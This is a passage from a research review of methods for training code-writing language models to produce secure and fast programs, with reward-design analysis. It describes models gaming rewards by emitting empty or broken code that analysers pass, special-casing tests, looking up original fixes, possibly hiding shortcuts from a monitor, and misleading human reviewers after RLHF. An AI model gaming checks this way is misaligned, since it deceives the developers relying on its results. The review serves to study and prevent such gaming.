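A test of the ordinary pairs shows how much they matter. The researchers kept all the security pairs but varied how many of the ordinary ones they used:

| Ordinary pairs used | Vulnerable programs | Problems solved |
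|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| 70% | 25.6% | 45.1% |

The model with the fewest vulnerable programs is by far the least useful. Phi-3 mini solved 42.8% of the problems before any security training. Xu and colleagues don't describe what the 10% model wrote, but the share of vulnerable programs fell from about 26% to 6% while the number of solved problems fell by two thirds, which suggests that much of its code was harmless because it did very little.

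ProSec's training data could contain such code too, because the researchers never ran tests on the repaired programs. They checked them for syntax errors, warnings and skipped sections. They knew that code without warnings can be useless. For example, if a task asks for a program that lists the files in a folder chosen by the user, a model can avoid the security problem by always listing a folder called "example". So ProSec uses repaired programs instead of any answer that the analyser doesn't flag. But the repaired program in the paper's illustration of this point would crash, because it passes a list to Python's `os.system`, which accepts only a single string.

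### Training only on the tokens that differ

A vulnerable program and its fix often differ in only a few tokens, as with MD5 and scrypt in the password example. Localized preference optimisation (LPO), introduced in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, uses this fact.

GPT-4o wrote the training data from prompts that each named one of 534 known security issues and often a Python library where such issues occur. For each prompt, it produced a task, an insecure program, a secure one and an explanation of the difference. CodeQL or Bandit found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. GPT-4o then revised the programs in response to the warnings, which lowered the share to 12.7% after one round and 9.4% after three. But after three rounds the programs were overcomplicated, and a model trained on them was slightly worse at both security and correctness.

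Training begins with SFT, which teaches the model to write the explanation and then the secure program. LPO comes next. Let $R$ be the explanation, $y_w$ the secure program and $y_l$ the insecure one. $M_w$ is the set of positions in the secure program where its tokens differ from the insecure program's, and $M_l$ is the matching set for the insecure program. A standard text-comparison tool finds both. The loss is

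$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma) + \alpha\,S\right]$$

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_{t\in M_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,R,y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_{t\in M_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,R,y_{l,<t})$$

The first term is SimPO restricted to the tokens that differ. $S$ is the total log-probability of the rest of the secure answer, which consists of the explanation and the unchanged code. The second term is therefore ordinary SFT on these tokens, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.05.

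A rough calculation shows why the restriction matters. Suppose the secure and insecure programs each have 100 tokens and differ in five, with 80 identical tokens after the difference. Those 80 tokens still affect SimPO's loss because the model predicts them from different preceding code. Making each of them 10% less likely in the insecure program lowers the loss about as much as making each of the five insecure tokens 80% less likely. SimPO can therefore reduce its loss by making good login code less likely after a call to MD5, without making the MD5 call itself less likely. LPO's preference term covers only the five differing tokens, so the model has to learn the difference between the two hash functions.

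The paper tested this by removing parts of the method one at a time. For StarCoder2 7B, an open code model, the results were:

| Training | Programs with a security issue | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SFT only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| SFT, then LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Same, with preferences on all tokens | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Same, without the SFT term in the loss | 8.0% | 27.4% |
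| Same, without explanations | 12.2% | 18.8% |

Preference training on all tokens did not improve security beyond what SFT had already achieved. Restricting it to the differing tokens cut the share of insecure programs by about two thirds. Without the SFT term, security appeared to improve further, but the model solved far fewer problems. The paper's explanation is reward hacking, with the model writing incoherent code in which an analyser finds nothing wrong.

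The paper also claims that LPO improves coding ability, which is true compared with the untrained models, but most of that improvement came from SFT. On a Python benchmark based on MBPP, LPO lowered pass@1 from its level after SFT by 0.3 to 3.5 points for all four models. On HumanEval, three models gained less than a point, while Mistral 7B dropped from 37.1% to 28.7%, losing most of its gain from SFT. For a developer who has already done SFT, LPO makes code much more secure, usually with a small loss of correctness but sometimes with a larger one.

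The results don't show how often programs are both working and secure, because the security benchmarks don't test correctness. This matters for the paper's claim that StarCoder2 after LPO writes more secure code than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude had a security issue in 46.6% of its programs but solved 92.3% of HumanEval. If each model's security and correctness rates applied to the same tasks and were independent, about 49% of Claude's programs would be both working and secure, compared with 34% for StarCoder2.

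The researchers also used the same tools, CodeQL and Bandit, to clean the training data and to score the trained models, a practice Kadam warns against. ProSec does the same with a different analyser.

### When the same programs face both checks

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) is the largest test of correctness and security on the same programs. It evaluates SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that do not fine-tune the model, CodeGuard+ and PromSec. CodeGuard+ changes how the model picks tokens, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The tasks were BigCodeBench's 1,140 Python problems, which have an average of 5.6 tests each, and 1,201 security-related problems with tests generated by a language model. A program counted as secure if the analysers CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer all found nothing.

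For each problem that a model had solved before, the researchers recorded what happened after they applied a method. These are the shares of working programs on BigCodeBench that turned into programs with no warnings that failed the tests:

| Model | SVEN: insecure before | SVEN: secure before | SafeCoder: insecure before | SafeCoder: secure before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 19% | 69% | 23% | 73% |
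| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3% | 34% | 1% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47% | 59% | 14% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 72% | 14% | 84% |

The published percentages imply that DeepSeek originally solved 368 problems, 146 of them with insecure code, and that SVEN turned 69 of those 146 programs into broken ones that drew no warnings. A study that measured only security would have counted all 69 as successes.

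Dai and colleagues read these programs to find out what had gone wrong, and did the same for the other methods:

| What happened to the insecure program | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable code was gone | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| Nonsense, such as one word repeated | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code for some other task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Still vulnerable, but the analysers missed it | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
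| Other, such as a missing import | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |

In every column, most of the apparent security came from deleting code. One problem required a function that creates files in a folder, writes a random number in each and returns a list of them. DeepSeek's original solution worked, but it used the folder name without checking it, so an attacker could have written outside the permitted directory. With CodeGuard+, only the imports and the first line of the function remained.

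Deleting flagged code explains only some of the damage. SVEN broke 132 of the 222 programs that had been working and secure, and SafeCoder broke 63 of them. The analysers had found no vulnerabilities in these programs, so there was no flagged code to delete. Dai and colleagues didn't examine this group by hand, although it's the larger one. A plausible explanation is that the training weakened the models' general ability to program, as happened in the ProSec experiment when the training included too few ordinary examples.

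These counts also leave out improvements. CodeGuard+ broke 17% of Qwen's secure, working programs, but Qwen solved more problems with CodeGuard+ than without it, so it must have gained more working programs than it lost. A model's answers can also change by chance between attempts, and the study has no comparison with a model given a second attempt or unrelated fine-tuning.

The joint rate takes both gains and losses into account, and on BigCodeBench every method except CodeGuard+ lowered it substantially. CodeGuard+, which doesn't involve training, raised it for CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered it for DeepSeek and StarCoder. It also had help that a developer wouldn't normally have, because the researchers specified which weaknesses it should avoid based on what the analysers had found in the original model's code.

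One objection is that a joint rate is too strict, because a program that fails one test out of six may need only a small correction. Dai and colleagues therefore added a score that gives partial credit. A program with a security warning still gets zero, but a program without one gets

$$\frac{e^{p}-1}{e-1}$$

where $p$ is the share of tests it passes. Passing half the tests earns 0.38 points and passing all of them earns 1. Most of the methods still scored lower than the original models, so the strict rule wasn't the main reason for their poor results.

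The study also gives a reason to doubt earlier security scores based on CodeQL alone. The researchers checked a sample of SVEN's programs by hand and found 21 with real vulnerabilities. CodeQL found two of them, Bandit three and Bearer nine. On BigCodeBench, CodeQL rated nearly 100% of programs as secure with or without any of the methods, so it could hardly have detected an improvement.

### How strict should a combined test be?

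Tessa and colleagues used a much stricter standard. Their benchmark, CodeSecEval, has tests that check both what a program does and whether it is vulnerable. A program had to pass these tests and checks by CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o, with GPT-4o acting as a security reviewer. SVEN and SafeCoder each made ten attempts at 67 tasks.

| Share of expected programs | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% |
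| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Pass the benchmark's tests | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Satisfy all four, as published | 7.0% | 10.2% |

The paper reports this as a drop from 66.3% to 7.0% for SVEN and from 54.6% to 10.2% for SafeCoder. It attributes both starting figures to CodeQL, but the 54.6% comes from Bandit. The final figures can't be right either, since programs can't pass all four checks more often than they pass the tests alone. If the results of the four checks are correct, the combined rate is at most 5.8% for SVEN and 3.0% for SafeCoder, so both methods do even worse than the paper reports. The published combined rates are almost the same as GPT-4o's, so they may not include the tests.

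However, these low rates don't show that security training broke the code, because Tessa and colleagues didn't test the original models, and CodeGen and CodeLlama are old and fairly weak. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran larger models without added security training on a different part of CodeSecEval. Only 9.3% of programs from Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and 12.9% of those from Qwen2.5 72B passed both the functional and the security tests. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that SVEN and SafeCoder would have had low scores even if the training had done no harm.

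Other choices made the combined test harder. SafeCoder could write at most 256 tokens per program and SVEN 300, which may have cut off longer solutions. Both models produced nothing in more than a fifth of attempts, and these counted as failures. GPT-4o may also have rejected good code, and when every reviewer must agree, one false alarm is enough to fail a program. When Dai and colleagues tried two other large models as security reviewers, one flagged 18 of 21 secure programs and the other flagged all 21.

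Neither re-evaluation included ProSec or LPO. Tessa and colleagues left out several newer methods because too little had been released to reproduce them or because they resembled methods already in the study. The finding that security training reduces the number of working, secure programs therefore applies to SVEN and SafeCoder, mostly on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. ProSec and LPO each include a component meant to preserve correctness, and their own ablations show that it makes a large difference, but the programs behind their security scores were not tested for correctness.

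### Fewer warnings, but how much more security?

A joint rate, the share of programs that both work and are secure, can still exaggerate security if an analyser decides which programs count as secure. Lunghi and colleagues show this with methods that use no training. In one, called Steering, a static analyser checks the program after every line the model writes. If the analyser raises a warning, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue.

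They tested Steering on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because solutions to them tend to trigger warnings. They calculated the joint rate in two ways. In one, a program counted as secure if it triggered no warnings from Semgrep, the analyser that guided the model, or from Bandit. In the other, a language model decided whether an attacker could exploit the program.

| Model | Works, no warnings: before → after | Works, judged secure: before → after |
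|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% |

For DeepSeek, the gain was 47 points according to the analysers and 12 according to the independent judge. For the Qwen models, the analysers showed a large improvement and the judge a small decline. Four analyser-guided methods were each tested on three models. The joint rate based on analyser warnings improved significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the joint rate based on the judge did so in only two.

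The judge agreed with each of two human experts on about 73% of a sample of programs, though the experts agreed with each other on only 66%. With 73 tasks, the study could also have missed a modest improvement, but there is little sign of one for the Qwen models, where six of the eight estimates were negative and one was zero. According to the judge, between 39% and 52% of the working programs that the analysers flagged before any guidance were already secure, so those warnings were false alarms and removing them couldn't make the programs safer.

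Acting on a false alarm can also break a program. On BaxBench, the server must be set to accept connections from other machines so that the tests can reach it, but Semgrep warns against this setting. Although the prompt included an instruction to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases where the original program had worked. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's servers that an attack succeeded against fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because some servers no longer accepted connections from other machines. The share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted every attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

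This makes it hard to say how much of the security gain from ProSec and LPO is real. Both methods used analyser warnings for training and for measuring security, so some of their gains could be the kind that disappeared on RiskyPy. But training on thousands of corrected programs might teach a model more than a warning in its prompt does. Running the trained models on CWEval, which tests and attacks the same program, would help settle this. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* cites CWEval but doesn't use it.

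## What does reinforcement learning on tests leave out, and can the reward include it?

SFT and DPO usually train a model on programs collected beforehand, while in test-reward training the model keeps writing new ones, and only their test results affect the reward. Several research groups have therefore added a security or speed score to the reward. This can greatly increase the share of programs that work and are also secure or fast, but combining the scores carelessly rewards the model for writing nothing.

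### How test results change the model

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task, the model writes a group of $n$ programs, and each program $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO then calculates the program's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

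where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Training maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

often with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ in program $i$, divided by its probability when the model wrote the program. Tokens in programs with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in programs with a negative advantage become less likely. The clipping limits each round of changes. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a token in a good program is 20% more likely than before, raising it further doesn't improve the objective. The model then writes new programs and the process repeats.

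Suppose the model writes eight programs for the password task and two pass all the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. If one passing program uses MD5 and the other uses scrypt, training reinforces both equally. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task even if seven of the eight are insecure.

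The same happens when all eight fail, so tasks that are too easy or too hard waste computing time. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to write secure code, compensates by adjusting the number of tasks in each batch. If half of the tasks in one batch produce mixed rewards, the next batch has twice as many tasks as the update needs.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the same clipping but typically estimates the expected reward with a second network, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

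### What happens to quality when only tests count

For a single task, a pass-or-fail reward should in theory not change what share of working programs are secure. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check this. It introduces REAL, which rewards both passing tests and code quality, but it also includes models trained with PPO on tests alone. The reward for those models was the share of tests passed, with a penalty for code that didn't run.

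They used three sets of Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of security weakness, SafeSQL asks for database queries that an attacker can't manipulate, and APPS+ consists of programming puzzles whose solutions also go through a type checker. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with program counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Tasks | Working programs, before → after | Share of working programs with no warnings, before → after |
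|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ (164) | 49 → 128 | 37% → 37% |
| APPS+ (519) | 306 → 346 | 18% → 18% |
| SafeSQL (85) | 55 → 74 | 91% → 4% |

On SecCodePLT+ and APPS+, the share stayed the same, as the theory predicts. The model solved many more of the security tasks, so the number of working and secure programs rose from 18 to 47, though nobody had trained it for security.

On SafeSQL, the training clearly improved test results but almost eliminated secure code. The number of working, secure programs fell from 50 to 3. Smaller versions of the model also ended up with almost no secure queries, so this probably wasn't chance. The insecure queries probably paste the user's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker insert commands of their own. Yao and colleagues don't explain the collapse. Perhaps pasted queries passed slightly more often on some tasks, and the model began using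 them on the rest because the same parameters produce all the programs.

Training on tests can also neglect speed. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained Qwen3-32B on PerfCodeBench, a set of tasks in six languages, each with a simple working program and a fast one written by an expert. With a pass-or-fail reward, 36.6% of the model's correct programs were no faster than the simple one, compared with 15.0% when the reward included speed.

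Before any training, it was 26%. The original model solved only 34 of the 306 test tasks, while the model trained on tests solved 153. Fast code may be harder to write for the additional tasks, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the test reward taught the model to write slower code.

### When the tests misstate the task

A reward based on tests is only as good as the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, describes what can go wrong when training tasks come from real software projects. The team takes a past code change from GitHub and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. The model gets a description of the problem and must write its own fix. An automatic check confirms that the tests fail without the original fix and pass with it.

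This check doesn't show that the tests match the description. Some descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the description, and others required the program to reproduce a typo from the original code. A model that does exactly what the description asks gets no reward for such a task.

The team built a model judge that explores each project and decides whether the task is clear and whether the tests fit it. Measured against human labels, the judge's best version had a precision of 76% and a recall of 87% on whether the tests fit. Reinforcement learning on the tasks it approved gave better results on two benchmarks of real software problems and about the same on a third. The tasks that a model never solved included many more bad ones, so some tasks that look hard may just have bad tests.

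Models can also pass tests without solving the problem. The simplest way is to special-case the tests. For the password task, a model could write a login function that accepts only the names and passwords in the tests. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the model overfitted to visible tests in 30% of its attempts at the training tasks. Those attempts passed 52% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Special-casing may not work very well, or the model may do it mainly on hard tasks, where it would otherwise have failed even more often.

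Looking up the answer was rarer but more successful. In 4% of attempts, the model retrieved the original solution or something close to it, and 72% of those attempts passed. To prevent this, the team added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt and lowers the reward for suspicious steps, such as searching for the original code change. AI agents acting as reviewers regularly looked for new tricks to add to the monitor's list.

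| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, nothing suspicious | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the other two rows, fell by almost eight percentage points. By that measure, the monitor made the model worse, but the model solved about 50% more tasks without suspicious steps. These gains depend on the monitor being right. The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the score, so a model that learned to hide its shortcuts would also have scored better. The examples of what the monitor looks for mostly involve finding an existing solution, so the results are weaker evidence about special-casing.

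### Why an empty program can earn a high reward

Rewarding a model for quality alone, the most direct way to train for it, fails quickly. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model for code in which their analyser found no flaws, and the model learned to write empty code or comments. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with PurpCode.

A weighted sum of quality and correctness seems like an obvious solution, but it can have the same flaw. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use the reward

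$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$$

where $R_{\text{sec}}$ is 1 if the analyser Bandit finds nothing and falls towards 0 as it finds more serious problems. If $R_{\text{func}}$ is the share of tests passed, an empty program earns $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.40$. A program that passes 60% of the tests but gets no credit for security earns $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.36$. The empty program wins, and would win against any program without security credit that passed less than two thirds of the tests.

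A gate avoids this by applying the weighted sum only to programs that pass every test and giving all others a reward of zero. The same four programs earn different rewards under each rule:

| Program | Pass or fail | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests, full security credit | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Passes all tests, no security credit | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Passes 60% of tests, no security credit | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
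| Empty | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

If these four programs formed a GRPO group, the weighted sum would give the partly working program an advantage of −0.91 and the empty one −0.75, so training would discourage the partly working program more. With the gate, both would have an advantage of −0.94.

Sijwali and Saha's actual reward favours the empty program even more. Their small model passed so few tests that it had little to learn from, so they gave partial credit. $R_{\text{func}}$ is 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints something, and the remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. An empty file is valid Python, runs without an error and gets full security credit, so it scores $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64$. The program that passes 60% of the tests scores 0.50, and even one that passes every test scores 0.60 if it gets no security credit.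 Raising the weight on correctness from 0.6 to above 0.625 would at least make a program that passes every test score higher than the empty file.

Their experiment doesn't show whether a model would exploit this. It was a pilot that tested each version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts. Bandit found no problems in any of the programs, so the security term was the same for all of them. The average reward was 0.40 for three versions and 0.41 for the fourth, which is almost exactly what the security term contributes by itself. (These averages seem to use the plain share of tests passed, since partial credit for valid Python would have made them higher.) Only 15% of one version's outputs were valid Python, yet all of its outputs counted as secure. The best version passed at least one test on only one of the 20 prompts.

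REAL also uses a weighted sum, and apparently weights the two scores equally. With equal weights, a program that fails every test but has no flaws gets the same reward as one that passes every test but has a flaw. However, REAL gives a reward of −1 to code that doesn't run, and the models usually learned to satisfy the analyser before they learned to pass the tests. Once all of a model's programs get full credit for quality, their rewards differ only by their test scores. A weighted sum can therefore work well if the model can solve enough of the tasks to get past the stage where it is rewarded mainly for code that has no flaws but fails the tests.

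To discourage empty answers, PurpCode gives the full reward only to answers that contain code. On prompts designed to lead to insecure programs, an answer earns 1 if it contains code in which Amazon's CodeGuru analyser finds no serious problem, 0.8 if it contains no code, and 0 if the code is insecure. Refusing earns something because some of the prompts ask for malicious code. But this also means a model earns more on average by refusing whenever its chance of writing secure code is below 80%. PurpCode balances this with harmless questions about security, on which refusing earns nothing. The trained model answered 97.9% of the harmless requests on one benchmark, up from 90.1%, so the reward for refusing doesn't seem to have made it overcautious.

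These security prompts have no tests, and PurpCode rewards correctness on separate programming tasks. A response that contains some code and no security flaws gets full credit even if it doesn't do what the prompt asked.

### Learned reward models

Writing tests for tens of thousands of security prompts takes a lot of work, and many analysers are slow or need complete programs. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a separate reward model to judge security. The method, SecCoderX, starts from databases of real vulnerabilities. A language model invents software projects in which these vulnerabilities could occur and writes 24,000 tasks that might provoke them. The 8-billion-parameter reward model then checks each answer for the weakness its task is meant to provoke.

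Across four sets of labelled code, the reward model averaged 81% recall and 59% precision, so about four in ten of its warnings were wrong. It did slightly better overall than GPT-4.1.

SecCoderX has no tests, so it needs another way to stop the model from deleting code. It compares each new program with the one that the original model wrote for the same task:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

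The format reward $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for a correctly formatted answer, and the vulnerability reward $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length reward $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30–50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or more than 50% longer. The structure reward $r_{\text{ast}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two programs' structures are, ignoring names.

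A secure program of similar length with a structural similarity of 0.8 earns $1 + 2 + 1 + 2 \times 1.8 = 7.6$. An insecure one earns 2, and an empty answer earns $1 + 2 - 2 - 4 = -3$. The last term therefore works like a gate, but it depends on resemblance to the old program instead of on tests, so copying a bug from the old program does not lower the reward. A secure program that is 60% longer than the original, with the same structural similarity, earns −6.2, which is less than the empty answer earns. SecCoderX could therefore discourage security fixes that need a lot of extra code.

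A model can also exploit a learned judge. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained models to build web pages and had a judge score the source code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code because it raised their scores. This didn't happen when software clicked through each page in a browser and the judge scored recordings of the interaction.

### Rewarding speed only in correct programs

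*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and found that rewards were commonly fixed weighted sums of several scores. It recommends against sums in which other scores can make up for failed tests, and suggests gating or filtering those scores instead. This is especially important for speed, because it's easy to write a fast program that gives the wrong answer.

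The drawback of a gate is that programs that fail get no feedback. Jing and colleagues address this in RLPF by ranking failures as well. An answer earns −0.05 if it contains no program, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives the wrong output. A correct program earns at least 0.15. Above that, its reward depends on how much of the gap between the simple program and the expert's program it closes:

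$$\text{closed gap} = \frac{T_{\text{simple}} - T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{simple}} - T_{\text{expert}}}$$

$T$ is running time, and values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. A program earns a bonus of 0.16 for beating the simple program and another 0.10 for matching the expert's. If the simple program takes 10 seconds and the expert's takes 2, a program that takes 4 seconds closes 75% of the gap and earns $0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91$. The ratio makes tasks comparable, since saving a millisecond can be a large improvement on one task and a trivial one on another.

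GRPO can discourage a correct program even though every correct program gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. Suppose a group contains one program that matches the expert (1.26), one that is correct but slow (0.15), one with the wrong output (0.10) and one that doesn't compile (0). Their advantages are 1.72, −0.44, −0.54 and −0.74. Training discourages the slow, correct program almost as much as the one with the wrong output, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would have given it an advantage of 1. If faster programs are also more likely to be incorrect, this could reduce correctness.

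Speed is also hard to measure accurately enough to train on. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) started with a collection of contest problems whose tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small disturbances could change which program looked faster. Timing programs on the busy machines that ran the training changed a program's rank among human solutions by 41 percentage points on average. GRPO can make this worse. If all the programs in a group are correct and equally fast, dividing by the standard deviation turns random timing differences into advantages as large as those from real speed differences.

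The researchers wrote tests with much larger inputs, kept 1,302 problems where human solutions clearly differed in speed, and ran the code on separate machines. Even then, simply rewarding shorter running times improved a combined measure of correctness and speed by only 15% and lowered correctness by 2–4%.

They then compared many other ways of including speed in the reward, such as imposing a strict time limit on each test or ranking each program against human solutions afterwards. They also varied how the reward combines speed with correctness, from weighted sums to gates. To choose the most promising combinations, they simulated training with human solutions of varying quality. The best ones raised the combined measure much further without lowering correctness, so the loss from the simple reward was avoidable.

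### Which rewards raised the joint rate?

In these studies, the quality criterion in the joint rate is security, a clean type check or speed. Jing and colleagues count a program as fast enough if it is faster than the simple program, while Chambon and colleagues require it to be at least as fast as the median human solution.

| Reward | Model and tasks | Compared with | Correctness | Joint rate |
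|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (Yao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, SecCodePLT+ | Test reward | 78.0% → 75.6% | 28.7% → 61.6% |
| | Same model, SafeSQL | Test reward | 87.1% → 85.9% | 3.5% → 85.9% |
| | Same model, APPS+ | Test reward | 66.7% → 66.7% | 12.1% → 62.0% |
| Gated speed (Jing and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B, PerfCodeBench | Test reward | 50.0% → 54.6% | 31.7% → 46.4% |
| Best speed rewards (Chambon and colleagues) | CWM 32B, contest problems | Test reward | About the same | 30.7% → 50.4% |
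| Learned reward model (Wu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CWEval | Original model | 60.2% → 56.1% | 32.9% → 34.3% |
| Analyser and separate tests (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 14B, CWEval in Python | Original model | 79.9% → 82.4% on HumanEval+, 68.5% → 66.4% on MBPP+ | 48.0% → 52.0% |

Wu and colleagues give partial credit for programs that pass only some tests, so their figures aren't strict joint rates.

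REAL's weighted sum of test and security rewards achieved the largest gains and reduced correctness only slightly, by four tasks out of 164 on SecCodePLT+ and one out of 85 on SafeSQL. On SecCodePLT+, it produced 101 programs that were both working and secure, compared with 47 from rewarding either one alone.

These gains are probably larger than a developer would see elsewhere, because the training and test tasks came from the same sources and the analyser that supplied the reward also scored the results. Yao and colleagues report that basing the reward on security tests instead of the analyser gave a much lower joint rate, 31.7% on SecCodePLT+. But they used the analyser to score both models, which favours the one trained on it.

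The APPS+ gains also came from problems that are fairly easy to fix. For example, the type checker flags missing type annotations, and adding them usually doesn't change what a Python program does. With the 7B model, a reward for quality alone raised the joint rate from 10.8% to 54.1% and lowered correctness by only 2.5 points. With a 0.5B model, the same reward cut correctness from 19.7% to 4.4%, possibly because useless code that passed the type checker was easier for the weaker model to write than working code.

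RLPF improved both correctness and speed, but Jing and colleagues trained each version only once. Removing the small bonus for matching the expert cut correctness from 54.6% to 39.9%, well below what the pass-or-fail reward achieved. It's hard to see why such a minor change would have so large an effect, and results may vary a lot between training runs. If so, RLPF's 4.6-point advantage in correctness over the test reward could be due to chance. The reduction in slow programs is more convincing, since every version that included speed in its reward produced a smaller share of them than the version trained on tests alone. On a different benchmark, the full method's programs were only 3.9% faster than the original model's on problems both could solve.

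Security gains are smaller on more independent tests. After PurpCode training, the share of programs with no CodeQL warnings rose from 39.6% to 98.4% on one benchmark. On CWEval, which tests each program and also attacks it, the gain was only four percentage points, apparently one task out of 25.

SecCoderX also had mixed results on CWEval. The joint score rose by 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 3.9 points for the 3B version, but fell by 0.9 points for CodeLlama 7B. The relative improvement of about 10% that SecCoderX reports also includes a benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether programs worked. All three models did somewhat better on ordinary programming problems after training, so the method doesn't seem to have damaged their general ability. Removing the term for structural similarity would have raised the 7B model's average joint score by half a point but lowered its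 correctness by 5.6 points.

Both studies also ran ProSec, the preference method that trains on repaired programs, and their results conflict. Wu and colleagues found that it lowered the joint score on CWEval for all three of their models, from 32.9% to 25.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Liu and colleagues found that it raised the joint rate of their 14B model from 48% to 56% on the Python tasks. This was a larger gain than PurpCode's, but with about 25 tasks, the difference between the two methods is also a single program.

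## What happens when the training signal is human approval?

Tests and analysers find only the problems that somebody has written a check for. Human approval can reflect both correctness and quality, because a programmer reading the code could notice any problem, from a missing salt to a duplicated expression. How well it does so depends on what the programmer notices in the time available. In a 2024 experiment, training on an imitation of human approval made wrong programs more convincing but did not increase the number of correct ones. Other studies suggest that developers judge correctness fairly well but often do not notice the difference between secure and insecure code.

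### More approval, no more working programs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B on correct solutions to APPS puzzles and then trained it with PPO on 2,165 problems.

The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people check code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. The researchers imitated this by giving a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They measured how easy a test was by how many of the original model's programs passed it.

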